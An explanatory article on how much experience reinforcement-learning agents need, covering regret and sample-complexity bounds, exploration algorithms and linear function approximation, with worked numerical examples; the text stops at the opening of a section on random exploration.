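# How fast a reinforcement-learning agent can learn from its own experience

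## What a reinforcement-learning agent learns from, and how its speed is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, gets better at a task by acting, receiving numerical rewards, and changing its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots, controllers for power systems and, now routinely, language models. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a cornerstone of the fine-tuning that makes language models follow instructions and reason. How fast an agent learns determines which tasks are worth giving it. An agent can play a video game for the equivalent of decades, but experience from a clinical trial or a robot arm is slow and expensive to collect.

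### The learning loop

An agent in a six-by-six maze, for example, starts in one corner and has to reach the exit in the opposite corner, ten moves away by the shortest route. The square it stands on is the state. In each state the agent chooses one of four actions: up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so one move in ten carries the agent sideways. After each action the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other move. One action and the environment's response make up one interaction, which researchers also call a sample or, in video games, a frame.

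An episode is one complete attempt at the maze, ending when the agent reaches the exit or has made 100 moves. This 100-move limit is the horizon. The return is the total reward from an episode, which is either 1 or 0 in this maze. The agent chooses its moves using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A table with 36 rows can hold the whole policy for the maze's 36 squares, but when the state is a camera image or a page of text, the policy is a neural network.

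Mathematicians describe all of this as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each action in each state, and a horizon. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The maze has 36 × 4 = 144 state-action pairs, and the agent starts without knowing where any of them leads.

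Many tasks have no natural end, and in others a quick success is worth more than a slow one. In both cases, theorists replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and multiply a reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, an exit on the tenth move counts for 0.91 and an exit on the sixtieth for 0.55. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, is roughly the number of steps over which a later reward still matters to a present choice.

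### Why the agent has to explore

Most machine learning uses labelled data. To train a network to tell cats from dogs, people collect photographs, label each one with the right answer, and adjust the network until its answers match. The photographs stay the same however badly the network does. In the maze, nobody labels each square with the right move, and the agent's own moves determine which squares it sees. If it stumbles on a 40-move route and keeps repeating it, it collects a reward in nearly every episode but gathers no evidence about the part of the maze where the ten-move route lies. To find the better route, it must explore by trying moves that look worse on present evidence and usually are worse.

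How much an agent has to explore depends on its access to the environment. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. With a simulator that accepts any query, the agent can try any move from any square as often as it likes, so it doesn't need to explore. In offline learning, the agent has only a log of earlier moves, perhaps another agent's. If the log contains no moves in the eastern half of the maze, the agent can't learn what is there, however much it computes. In online learning, the agent has only its own experience, so it has to reach a distant square to learn about it. Two estimates of learning speed for the same maze can therefore differ widely and both be right, if one is for an agent with a simulator and the other is for an agent that has to travel to each square.

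### How reward changes the policy

Policy gradients are the family of training methods that recurs most often in work on language models. The idea, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* puts it, is to push up the probability of actions that lead to higher return and to push down the probability of those that lead to lower return. The agent runs N episodes with its present policy and then computes

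$$\nabla_\theta J \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,(R_i-b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, J for the expected return, and π for the probability the policy gave to action a, which the agent took in state s at step t of episode i. The last factor is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. The factor before it, the episode's return R minus a baseline b (the expected return), sets the size and sign of the change.

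A single junction in the maze illustrates the sum. The policy turns right there with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so both turns are equally likely. Four episodes pass the junction once each. Two turn right and reach the exit. Two turn left, and one reaches the exit while the other runs out of moves. The average return is 0.75, which serves as the baseline. Each right turn contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The successful left turn contributes −0.125, because it pushes θ towards turning left, and the failed one contributes +0.375. The total is 0.5, which averages to 0.125 per episode. Increasing θ by that amount raises the probability of turning right from 50% to about 53%. If the failed episode had also reached the exit, every return would have equalled the baseline and the policy would not have changed, even if right is the better turn.

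This kind of learning is slow because the signal is noisy. *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, attributes the noise to judging every action in an episode by the same return. When the agent reaches the exit after 60 moves, the update credits all 60, including the ones that led into dead ends. One standard remedy is to weigh each action only by the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot affect what has already happened. This doesn't help in the maze because the only reward comes at the end.

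A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state onward under a given policy. With a good estimate of this function, the agent can judge an action by whether it led to a better state, without waiting for the end of the episode.

### What pretraining adds

The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete response, or one complete run if the model is using tools. For mathematics and programming tasks, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of unit tests. Because a response may contain thousands of tokens but receive only one reward, it is usually more convenient to measure a language model's experience in episodes.

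A policy that chose tokens at random would almost never write a working program, so it would have no rewards to learn from. Pretraining, or training on existing data before any reinforcement learning, produces a base model whose responses are already grammatical, mostly relevant, and sometimes correct, so some of them can earn a reward. The model's pass rate on a problem is the share of episodes in which it solves that problem. If the pass rate is 5%, 64 attempts contain about three successes on average, and the chance of seeing none is under 4%. If it is one in ten thousand, 64 attempts contain a success less than 1% of the time, and the model learns nothing about the problem from nearly all of that experience. The agent in the maze and a game-playing agent trained from scratch both start without pretraining.

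### Interactions, computation and elapsed time

An agent's learning speed can be measured by the number of interactions (or episodes) it needs, by computation (the number of arithmetic operations spent on choosing actions, running the simulator and updating the policy), or by elapsed time in hours or days. People who compare agents often quote the measure on which their own does best.

An invented example shows how much these measures of speed can differ. A simulated robot has to learn to cross a room, and the simulator provides ten interactions a second. Agent A learns the task in ten million interactions and uses a million operations on each. Agent B needs only one million interactions but uses fifty million operations on each. In this example, the hardware always keeps up with the simulator, and the operation counts exclude the simulator's own computation.

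| | Interactions | Operations | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, one simulator | 10 million | 10 trillion | 11.6 days |
| Agent A, 1,000 simulators in parallel | 10 million | 10 trillion | 17 minutes |
| Agent B, one simulator | 1 million | 50 trillion | 28 hours |

The thousand simulators save eleven days but don't reduce the number of interactions. In practice they may even increase it, because a thousand copies of the agent keep acting on the same policy until the next update. Agent B needs the fewest interactions of any agent in the table but the most computation. The same trade-off appears in theory. According to Chen and colleagues, algorithms that first estimate how the environment behaves and then plan with that estimate can achieve the smallest possible number of samples, but they need more memory and computation than algorithms that skip the estimate.

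Published results show the same divergence. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compared agents trained on Atari video games, a standard test. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 agent, took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames for each game. MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 agent, processed 20 billion in 12 hours. It got through a hundred times the experience in a nineteenth of the time because it used parallel simulators and tens of specialised chips. At 60 frames a second, DQN's frames amount to 38.6 days of play and MuZero's to more than ten years (Dorner gives the DQN figure in "hours", evidently a slip).

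Which measure matters depends on what is scarce. Dorner cites a 2019 system that could generate a billion frames of a simulated environment for 25 dollars. At that price interactions are nearly free, so the cost of computation matters most. A physical robot that acts ten times a second would need more than three years of nonstop operation to gather as many, and it would wear out before then, so for a robot the number of interactions matters most.

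### What counts as having learned

These numbers are meaningful only for a stated level of performance. Dorner defines sample efficiency as 1 divided by the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. Fixing the score and counting samples gives a clearer comparison than fixing the number of samples and comparing scores, because needing twice as many samples means half the efficiency, while twice the score need not mean twice the skill. The choice of threshold can also change which agent looks faster. The agent LASER scored well after 200 million frames, but its score had risen in an unusually straight line, so it showed no gain in efficiency at the lower scores Dorner used as thresholds. In games between opponents, the threshold is often a rating such as Elo, in which a difference in points corresponds to a probability of winning.

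Theorists add a demand for confidence, since luck plays a part in every training run. Chen and colleagues define sample complexity as the minimum number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. The error has a precise form in Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A learned policy is ε-accurate if, from every state s,

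$$V^{\hat\pi}(s)\;\ge\;V^{\star}(s)-\varepsilon$$

where V on the left is the value of the learned policy and V* the value of the best possible one. In the maze, without discounting, the best policy nearly always gets out within 100 moves. An ε of 0.05 therefore asks for a policy that gets out in roughly 95% of episodes or more, from whichever square it starts. A confidence of 90% asks that at least nine training runs in ten produce such a policy. Someone who cares only about episodes that begin in the usual corner has set an easier task, because the agent can then leave remote squares unexplored, and the number of interactions should come out lower.

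The number of test episodes also limits how confident people can be in a finished agent's pass rate. An agent with a true pass rate of 86% would still pass all of 20 test episodes about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the pass rate is at least 95% takes 59 test episodes without a failure.

### The order of an estimate

With the task, the threshold and the confidence fixed, an estimate of learning speed proceeds in four steps.

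1. Find the minimum experience, that is, the number of interactions below which no algorithm can reach the threshold if it knows nothing about the task beforehand. Theory supplies this number in its sharpest form for tasks like the maze, with a finite list of states and no resemblance between them to exploit.

2. Correct it. A video game has far more possible screens than any agent could visit, and agents learn such games all the same, because similar screens call for similar actions. Regularities of this kind bring the number down, as do pretrained knowledge and methods that reuse each interaction many times. Sparse or noisy rewards and inefficient algorithms push it up.

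3. Convert the corrected number into cost: multiply the interactions by the computation that each requires, and work out how many of them can run side by side and how many must wait for earlier ones to finish.

4. Check the result against learning curves, the plots of performance against experience that researchers have measured on comparable tasks. If the estimate promises competence a hundred times sooner than any measured agent has shown it, the likeliest explanation is an error in the second step.

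## The least experience needed when nothing is known about the task

An agent that knows nothing about a task has to try its actions often enough to tell the good from the bad. For tasks with finitely many states, theorists have proved how many episodes this takes, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Their argument starts with a choice between two actions and extends to a whole task.

### Telling two actions apart

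Suppose each of two levers gives a reward of 1 or 0. One gives 1 half the time and the other 55% of the time, so their average rewards differ by ε = 0.05. The agent doesn't know which is which and can only pull them and compare the averages. After n pulls of each lever, luck typically shifts the difference between the averages by about 0.7/√n. With 100 pulls of each, that is 0.07, which is larger than ε. The better lever comes out ahead in 95% of runs only after about 540 pulls of each. Because the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of pulls, the number needed grows as 1/ε², so a difference half as large takes four times as many pulls to detect.

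The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one observation provides, on average, for telling two probability distributions apart. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that, when ε is at most ¼, one pull provides at most 4ε² units of evidence for telling a lever that pays half the time from one that pays with probability ½ + ε. Evidence from separate pulls adds up. To be wrong with probability at most δ, the agent needs a total that grows as log(1/δ), so it needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² pulls, however cleverly it analyzes them. This number grows slowly as δ shrinks, so reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% less than doubles it.

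### From two levers to a whole task

Domingues and colleagues extend the argument to S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps by constructing a family of tasks designed to be hard to learn. The agent starts every episode in a waiting state, where it can stay until a deadline. It then moves through a branching tree of states to one of many end points, where it chooses one of A actions. That action sends it to a good state or a bad state, where it stays until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives none. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of time step, end point and action makes the good state slightly more likely. Rewards begin at the same step however long the agent waited, so waiting does not reduce the total reward it can collect.

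The deadline falls a third of the way through the episode, which leaves H/3 possible moments. At least a quarter of the states are rooms, and each room has A levers, so there are on the order of HSA combinations of moment, room and lever. The agent tests only one combination per episode and learns nothing about the others from the result.

The good state pays for a stretch of steps proportional to H. A difference of ε in the return therefore corresponds to a difference of only about ε/H in the probability of reaching the good state. By the two-lever argument, detecting a difference that small takes on the order of H²/ε² trials. Multiplying the trials per combination by the number of combinations gives the minimum number of episodes:

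$$N \;\gtrsim\; HSA \times \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\times\log\frac{1}{\delta} \;=\; \frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

To cover every possible algorithm, the proof considers a version of the building in which no combination is better than the rest. An algorithm that works reliably in all the other versions has to test the combinations in this one too, because it can't rule out a better one without testing.

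### A worked example, and whether the bound applies to it

In a task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and a horizon of 100 steps, where the reward is at most 1 per step, the maximum return is 100. If the agent must find a policy within ε = 10 of the best, H³SA/ε² is 10⁶ × 10⁴ / 100, or 10⁸ episodes, which is 10¹⁰ steps. At ten steps a second, that would take 32 years.

These figures leave out the logarithm and the constant, which is 1/3456 in the bound that Domingues and colleagues prove. The example also breaks two of their theorem's conditions. The theorem requires ε to be at most H/24, which is 4.2 here, and it requires a number of states that exactly fills the branching corridors, which 1,000 does not. A second version of the theorem allows other numbers of states but does not state its constant. The example meets the remaining conditions, since δ can be 5%, below the limit of 1/16, and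 100 steps are more than enough to walk to any room.

The limit on ε comes from placing the lobby deadline a third of the way through the episode. If the deadline is at step 16, the same proof covers ε = 10. With ten-way corridors leading to 1,000 rooms, the task has 1,114 states. The 16 moments, 1,000 rooms and 10 levers make 160,000 combinations. The good state now gives reward for 80 steps, and the best combination raises the chance of reaching it from 50% to 75%, so the expected return rises from 40 to 60. For δ = 5%, the proof shows that the agent needs an average of at least 9.2 trials per combination. The proven minimum is therefore about 1.5 million episodes, or 150 million steps. The formula without its constant gives roughly seventy times as many episodes, so its figure of 10⁸ is better treated as a rough scale than as a proven minimum.

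The calculation also leaves out resemblances between states and pretrained knowledge, which enter an estimate only when the minimum is corrected.

### Regret, and keeping the units straight

The minimum above applies to an agent that people judge only by its final policy. When performance during learning matters too, theorists use regret, the total return that the agent loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. Over K episodes it is

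$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\star}-V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

where V* is again the best policy's expected return and the other term is that of the policy the agent follows in episode k. If the best policy earns 60 per episode and the agent earns 40 in each of its first thousand episodes, its regret is 20,000.

Domingues and colleagues use the same building to show that, when K is at least HSA, any algorithm has a regret of at least the order of √(H³SAK) on some task. Dividing by K gives an average loss per episode of √(H³SA/K), which falls to ε when K reaches H³SA/ε². In the example, the regret after 10⁸ episodes is on the order of 10⁹, or 10 per episode.

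The power of H in these formulas depends on two conventions. In the building, the same lever in the same room can have different odds at different moments. Theorists call such transitions stage-dependent. If the odds don't change during an episode, the agent has no need to test each moment separately, and one factor of H disappears. The other convention is the unit of experience. Domingues and colleagues use T for the number of episodes, while Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use T for the number of steps, which is H times larger. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with T for steps, the results are:

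| | Stage-dependent transitions | Stage-independent transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find an ε-optimal policy | H³SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² |
| Steps to find an ε-optimal policy | H⁴SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| Regret, from the number of episodes K | √(H³SAK) | √(H²SAK) |
| Regret, from the number of steps T | √(H²SAT) | √(HSAT) |

The expression H³SA/ε² appears twice, once as a number of episodes and once as a number of steps. Each episode has H steps, so with a horizon of 100, confusing the two gives an error of a factor of 100.

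### The cost of exploring at random

An agent can need far more experience than these minimums if it explores badly. For example, a task might work like a combination lock with 20 positions and two choices at each. The right choice moves the agent to the next position, the wrong one ends the attempt, and the agent gets a reward only when the lock opens. An agent that chooses at random needs 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about a million, to open the lock, and each extra position doubles that number.

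Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a lock of this kind to test ε-greedy exploration, a common method in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small fixed probability ε (unrelated to the error ε above). On problems with a single choice per episode, such as the two levers, the method is somewhat slower than the best ones, but on the lock its regret grows exponentially with the number of positions.

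*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) explains how Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, can fail to learn. If all the estimates start at zero, a failed attempt brings a reward of zero and changes none of them, so the agent learns nothing even from a million failures.

A directed explorer remembers which choice ended each attempt. Every failure rules out one wrong choice at one position, so the explorer fails at most 20 times and opens the lock by the 21st attempt. If the right choice sometimes fails by chance, the explorer has to repeat some tests, but the number of attempts still grows only polynomially with the size of the lock.

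To test a choice at position 12, the agent must first make eleven moves that teach it nothing new. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues call this deep exploration in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). They argue that an agent can also take exponentially long to learn if it experiments only when its next action will be informative, because it never plans a route to an untested choice several moves away.

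### Optimism as a way to explore

One way to make an agent plan such routes is to have it overrate whatever it has rarely tried. Azar and colleagues built this principle, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, into an algorithm named upper confidence bound value iteration, or UCBVI. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It uses its counts of past transitions to estimate where each action leads.
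2. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus is large for actions with few trials and shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n trials. An action it has never tried gets the highest value possible.
3. It works backwards from the last step to find the plan with the highest total, bonuses included.

It then follows that plan for the episode and updates its counts. In the lock, an untried choice at position 12 has the highest possible value, so the best plan makes the eleven known choices to reach it.

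The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, the plan's estimated value is at least the true value of the best policy. The agent therefore loses at most the difference between the plan's estimated value and its true value. This difference comes from bonuses and estimation errors along the plan's route, and both shrink as the agent gathers data there. The total regret is therefore roughly the sum of the bonuses on the actions the agent took.

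That sum explains why UCBVI reaches the lower bound. An action's bonus is roughly √(variance/n), where the variance measures how much the value of the next state varies. With stage-dependent transitions, there are HSA combinations of step, state and action, and the bonuses add up to at most about √(HSA × total variance). The variances within one episode add up to the variance of the episode's return, which is at most about H². Over K episodes the total is at most about H²K, which gives a regret of √(H³SAK), the same as the lower bound. Bounding the variance by H² separately at each of the HK steps would give the looser √(H⁴SAK). Azar and colleagues proved the corresponding result for stage-independent transitions, √(H²SAK) up to logarithms.

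The full bound has a further term, 2500·H²S²A multiplied by a squared logarithm, which matters a great deal at realistic sizes. With the numbers from the worked example, the bound guarantees an average loss below 10 only after about 10¹⁷ episodes. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) gets a constant of about 1,700 for the same term, which makes little difference. The agent may well learn much sooner than the bound guarantees, but these proofs don't show that it will.

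### Removing the last logarithms

Chi and colleagues describe another optimistic algorithm, MVP, which stays within logarithmic factors of the lower bound however few episodes there are, though those factors can be large. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) lists the regret of a modified version of MVP as √(H³SAK·(log K)⁵). After K = 10⁸ episodes, the logarithmic factor multiplies the regret by about 1,500.

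In October 2026, Zamir and colleagues published the first algorithm whose regret matches √(H³SAK) with no logarithmic factor, once K is large enough. They trace the logarithm in UCBVI's regret bound to the algorithm's bonus, which contains a fixed factor of about log K so that the estimates are almost never too low. That factor enlarges the bonus at every visit to every state. Their algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, instead uses a logarithm that shrinks as visits accumulate. Some estimates then fall below the true value, and most of the new mathematics shows that these errors stay small as they pass from later steps of the plan to earlier ones.

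The bound on its expected regret is

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{H^3SAK}+H^3S^2A(\log K)^2\right)$$

The first term dominates only when K exceeds roughly H³S³A times a further power of log K. In the worked example, that means more than 10¹⁶ episodes, so the result settles a theoretical question but doesn't lower the estimate of 10⁸. The same holds for finding a near-optimal policy. Zamir and colleagues match the lower bound up to a constant when ε is below 1/(S·(log(eHSA))²), or about five millionths of a point out of 100 in the example. They leave stage-independent transitions to future work.

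### The hardest task of a given size, and the task at hand

These are all minimax bounds, so they describe the best that any algorithm can do on the task that is hardest for it, among all tasks with the same S, A and H. Many tasks of that size are far easier. The 20-position lock has 22 states (20 positions, one for "open" and one for "failed"), two actions and a horizon of 20. Its transitions are stage-independent, so for ε = ½ the formula H²SA/ε² gives about 70,000 episodes. The directed explorer needed 21 episodes, because in this lock a single trial of a choice shows whether it is right. Osband and colleagues add that algorithms designed for the worst case tend to be too cautious on typical tasks.

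Instance-dependent bounds describe one particular task instead. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, restate the lower bound for a fixed task with a single best policy. For an algorithm that learns well on every task, regret eventually grows with log K instead of √K:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\;\approx\;\log K\times\frac{\text{return lost per exploratory episode}}{\text{evidence gained per exploratory episode}}$$

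The agent needs enough evidence to rule out "confusing" alternatives, which are environments that behave exactly like the real one wherever the best policy goes but have a different best policy. Following the real environment's best policy can never reveal the difference, so the agent has to give up some return to explore elsewhere. The bound is set by the alternative that is hardest to rule out when the agent explores as efficiently as possible.

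For the two levers, each pull of the worse one adds 0.05 to the regret and provides about 0.005 units of evidence, so regret grows as about 10·log K. After a million pulls, regret is about 140, while the minimax scale, √(AK), is about 1,400. After a hundred million pulls, they are about 180 and 14,000. The two results are compatible because the worst case in the minimax bound changes with K. At a million pulls, it is a pair of levers that differ by about a thousandth, which is too little for the agent to detect reliably.

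Reaching the instance-dependent bound on a whole task is harder. Boone and colleagues note that existing algorithms can do it in principle, but no practical one is known because searching through all the confusing alternatives is generally intractable. Their own algorithm avoids the search by randomly drawing one environment that is plausible given the data. If the best policy for that environment does badly in the agent's current model, the agent explores for an episode. Otherwise, it follows the policy that looks best. The algorithm's regret grows as log K, but with a constant that depends on an exploration policy that must be chosen in advance.

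Optimism can also be a poor choice for a particular task. In *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, Kone and Jamieson (2026) built an environment where the agent can discover the best policy only by first taking a series of inferior actions. Optimistic algorithms mostly followed the route with the highest estimated value, and their chance of reaching some states shrank exponentially with the number of states. Kone and Jamieson's own algorithm, which also samples plausible environments, had its largest advantage in this environment.

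Someone estimating learning speed before training usually knows S, A and H, which are all the minimax formula requires. The instance-dependent bound requires quantities the agent has yet to learn, such as how much better the good actions are than the bad ones and how much evidence an exploratory episode will provide.

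## How regularities in a task reduce the experience needed

The minimum experience for tasks like the maze grows with the number of states, which makes this minimum useless for a video game. A game might have a billion distinguishable situations (S), ten actions (A) and a horizon of 100 steps (H). If the agent may fall short of the best return by 10 points out of 100 (ε), the formula H³SA/ε² gives 10¹⁴ episodes.

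To learn such a game, an agent has to generalise. It uses function approximation, which means computing a state's value with a function, such as a neural network, instead of looking it up in a table. Experience in one state then also changes the estimates for similar states. How much experience this saves depends on how the states resemble each other, and some resemblances that look helpful save almost nothing.

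### When features take the place of states

The theory is clearest when the function is a weighted sum. A designer describes each pair of state and action by d numbers, its features, and the agent learns a weight for each feature. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study linear Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities and the rewards are both weighted sums of the features:

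$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s'),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\theta_{h,i}$$

The agent knows the features φ but not μ or θ, which can differ from one step h to the next.

A building with a billion rooms and 20 magic doors fits this definition. Every action in every room sends the agent through one of the doors, and the agent knows how likely each door is. It doesn't know where the doors lead, but each door leads to the same rooms with the same probabilities, whichever room the agent came from. The agent therefore only has to learn where the 20 doors lead, instead of learning separately what each action does in each room.

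LSVI-UCB, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues analyse, plans backwards from the last step and adds bonuses for uncertainty, as UCBVI does. But it fits the weights to all past episodes by least squares instead of keeping a separate average for each state. The bonus for an action shrinks as the agent gathers evidence about its features, from any room. Once the agent has often used door 7, an action that nearly always leads through that door gets a small bonus, even in a room the agent has never entered.

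Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after T steps is at most on the order of √(d³H³T), which doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. Over K episodes of H steps this is √(d³H⁴K), so the average loss falls to ε after about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. (Jin and colleagues give an episode count smaller by a factor of H, but it doesn't follow from their regret bound.) With 20 features, the billion-state game needs 8 × 10⁹ episodes instead of 10¹⁴.

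Much of the eight billion comes from the algorithm and its analysis. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Hu and colleagues (2022) reduced the regret to about dH√T, which is the lowest possible up to logarithmic factors. That corresponds to d²H³/ε² episodes, or 4 million in the example. Other researchers found an error in the first version of the proof, which Hu and colleagues then repaired.

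These guarantees require very accurate features. If the true transition probabilities differ from a weighted sum by up to ζ, the bound of Jin and colleagues allows an extra loss on the order of ζdH². In the example, dH² is 200,000, so an error of one part in 20,000 can add a loss of about 10 points, which is the whole tolerance.

### Why good features can fail

A linear Markov decision process is a strong assumption. Several results show that a weaker assumption, that the agent has features from which it can compute the value of each action under the best policy, is not enough for it to learn to act well from limited experience.

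Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) show in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent can need a huge amount of experience even when its features represent the optimal values fairly well. Their example is a path that forks repeatedly. With 29 forks there are 2²⁹, or about 537 million, end points, and only one gives a reward. Each end point's features are a random direction in a space with many dimensions. Such directions are nearly at right angles, and 2,600 dimensions are enough to keep the overlap between any two of them below 0.25. If the weights equal the direction of the rewarding end point, the weighted sum of the features is 1 there and within 0.25 of zero at every other end point, so it approximates the optimal values. But the agent can't find the right weights until it finds the reward, and visiting any other end point rules out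 only that one. It therefore needs hundreds of millions of attempts, even though it knows where each fork leads.

The approximation error matters in this example, but a task can be hard to learn even without it. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, constructed tasks in which the optimal values are exactly linear in the features. One action among exponentially many is special and gives a sizeable reward. The others give nothing until the last step, where they have a tiny chance of a reward that depends slightly on which action is special. For a horizon of 50 steps, that chance is at most about one in two billion. The agent must either guess the special action or wait for one of these rare rewards. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features or with the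 horizon, whichever gives the smaller number, even with a simulator that accepts any query.

Near the end of these tasks, the best action is only very slightly better than the rest. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that a clear gap between the best and second-best actions in every state makes learning easy with a simulator, but an agent limited to its own experience can still need exponentially many episodes. In the paper's construction, every move has at least a 50% chance of ending in a dead state. The agent therefore reaches the thirtieth step at most about once in 500 million episodes, while an agent with a simulator can start there.

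Both constructions with exactly linear values use a number of actions that grows exponentially with the number of features, d, so these proofs don't cover tasks with few actions, such as a game with ten buttons. Randomness also matters. Weisz and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier one by Wen and Van Roy, who showed that if rewards and transitions are deterministic and the optimal values are exactly linear, an agent can learn while acting suboptimally at most d times.

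Suppose an agent computes the values at step 30 from a guess about the values at step 31. In a linear Markov decision process, the transitions are linear in the features, so the result is always a weighted sum of the features, even if the guess is wrong. Least squares can therefore find it from data about other states. The hard tasks differ because only their optimal values are sure to have this form. While the agent's guesses are still wrong, the values computed from them may not be a weighted sum of the features, and the agent can then learn little about one state from data about another.

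Researchers have tried to weaken this assumption without losing efficient learning. Linear Bellman completeness requires only that, if the agent estimates the values at one step with a linear function and takes the best action according to that estimate, the resulting values for the step before are also linear. Earlier algorithms for this case needed few interactions but an impractical amount of computation. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave the first algorithm whose computation is also polynomial, provided the number of actions is a fixed constant. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs Is as Easy as in Linear MDPs* (Weisz, 2023) showed that a polynomial number of interactions is enough if the values of every policy are linear, but its algorithm also needs too much computation to be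 practical.

| What is exactly linear in the known features | Learning from own experience | Learning with a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy | Exponential | Exponential |
| The optimal values | Exponential | Exponential |
| The optimal values, with a clear gap between best and second-best actions | Exponential | Polynomial |
| The optimal values, in a fully deterministic task | Polynomial | Polynomial |
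| The values of every policy | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| The transitions and rewards | Polynomial | Polynomial |

### A general measure of structure

Linear tasks are only one kind with structure an agent can exploit. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) proposes a single measure that covers many kinds. The measure applies to an agent that chooses among a set of candidate value functions, such as all weighted sums of the features.

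The first ingredient is the Bellman residual. For a candidate f at step h, it is the difference between the value f gives to an action and the value implied by the reward and by f at the next step:

$$f_h(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\,\right]$$

The optimal value function has a residual of zero everywhere. To test a candidate value function, the agent follows some policy to step h and measures the candidate's average residual over the states it reaches at that step.

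A test is ε-independent of earlier tests if some candidate has a residual larger than ε on it, but the square root of the sum of that candidate's squared residuals on the earlier tests is at most ε. The Bellman eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of tests, at any step of the episode, for which some ε′ ≥ ε makes every test ε′-independent of those before it.

The dimension limits how many times new data can refute a candidate that fitted all the earlier data. In a linear Markov decision process with d features, each independent test must examine a new direction, so the dimension is about d, up to logarithms. In the task with 29 forks, the candidates could be "end point 1 gives the reward", "end point 2 gives the reward", and so on. Each visit refutes only one candidate, so the dimension is about 537 million. The dimension is therefore much smaller for the easy linear tasks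 than for this hard one, even though the hard task's features also looked good.

The GOLF algorithm uses this property. It keeps all the candidates that fit the data so far and follows the one with the highest predicted return. If the actual return falls short, the new data rule out that candidate. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the dimension, the horizon and the logarithm of the number of candidates, provided the set of candidates is also closed under the backward step described above. Two older families of learnable tasks, those with low Bellman rank and those with low eluder dimension, have a low Bellman eluder dimension. These families include tasks with few states, tasks with a few hidden states behind complicated observations, and linear Markov decision processes.

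For a neural network, nobody can usefully calculate the dimension in advance. The residual depends on the environment's transitions, which the agent has not yet learned, and the longest sequence of tests depends on every function the network could represent. A large network can usually fit all the earlier data and still be wrong about a new screen, so in the worst case nearly every screen may count as an independent test. Trained networks generalise much better than that, but the dimension does not account for how training selects one function among the many that fit.

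*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduces the decision-estimation coefficient, which weighs the return an agent loses by taking an action against the information the action provides about the environment. The coefficient gives a lower bound on regret and an algorithm whose regret comes close to it. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) explains that the upper and lower bounds don't match exactly. One remaining difference is a term for the difficulty of estimating the environment, which appears only in the upper bound. The coefficient is also hard to calculate for a neural network, because it requires a worst case over all the environments the agent considers possible.

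### Learning from random play

The common algorithms DQN and PPO (a policy-gradient method) explore largely at random. Random exploration takes exponentially long on the combination lock, yet these algorithms solve many games. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) looks for the property that the solvable games share.

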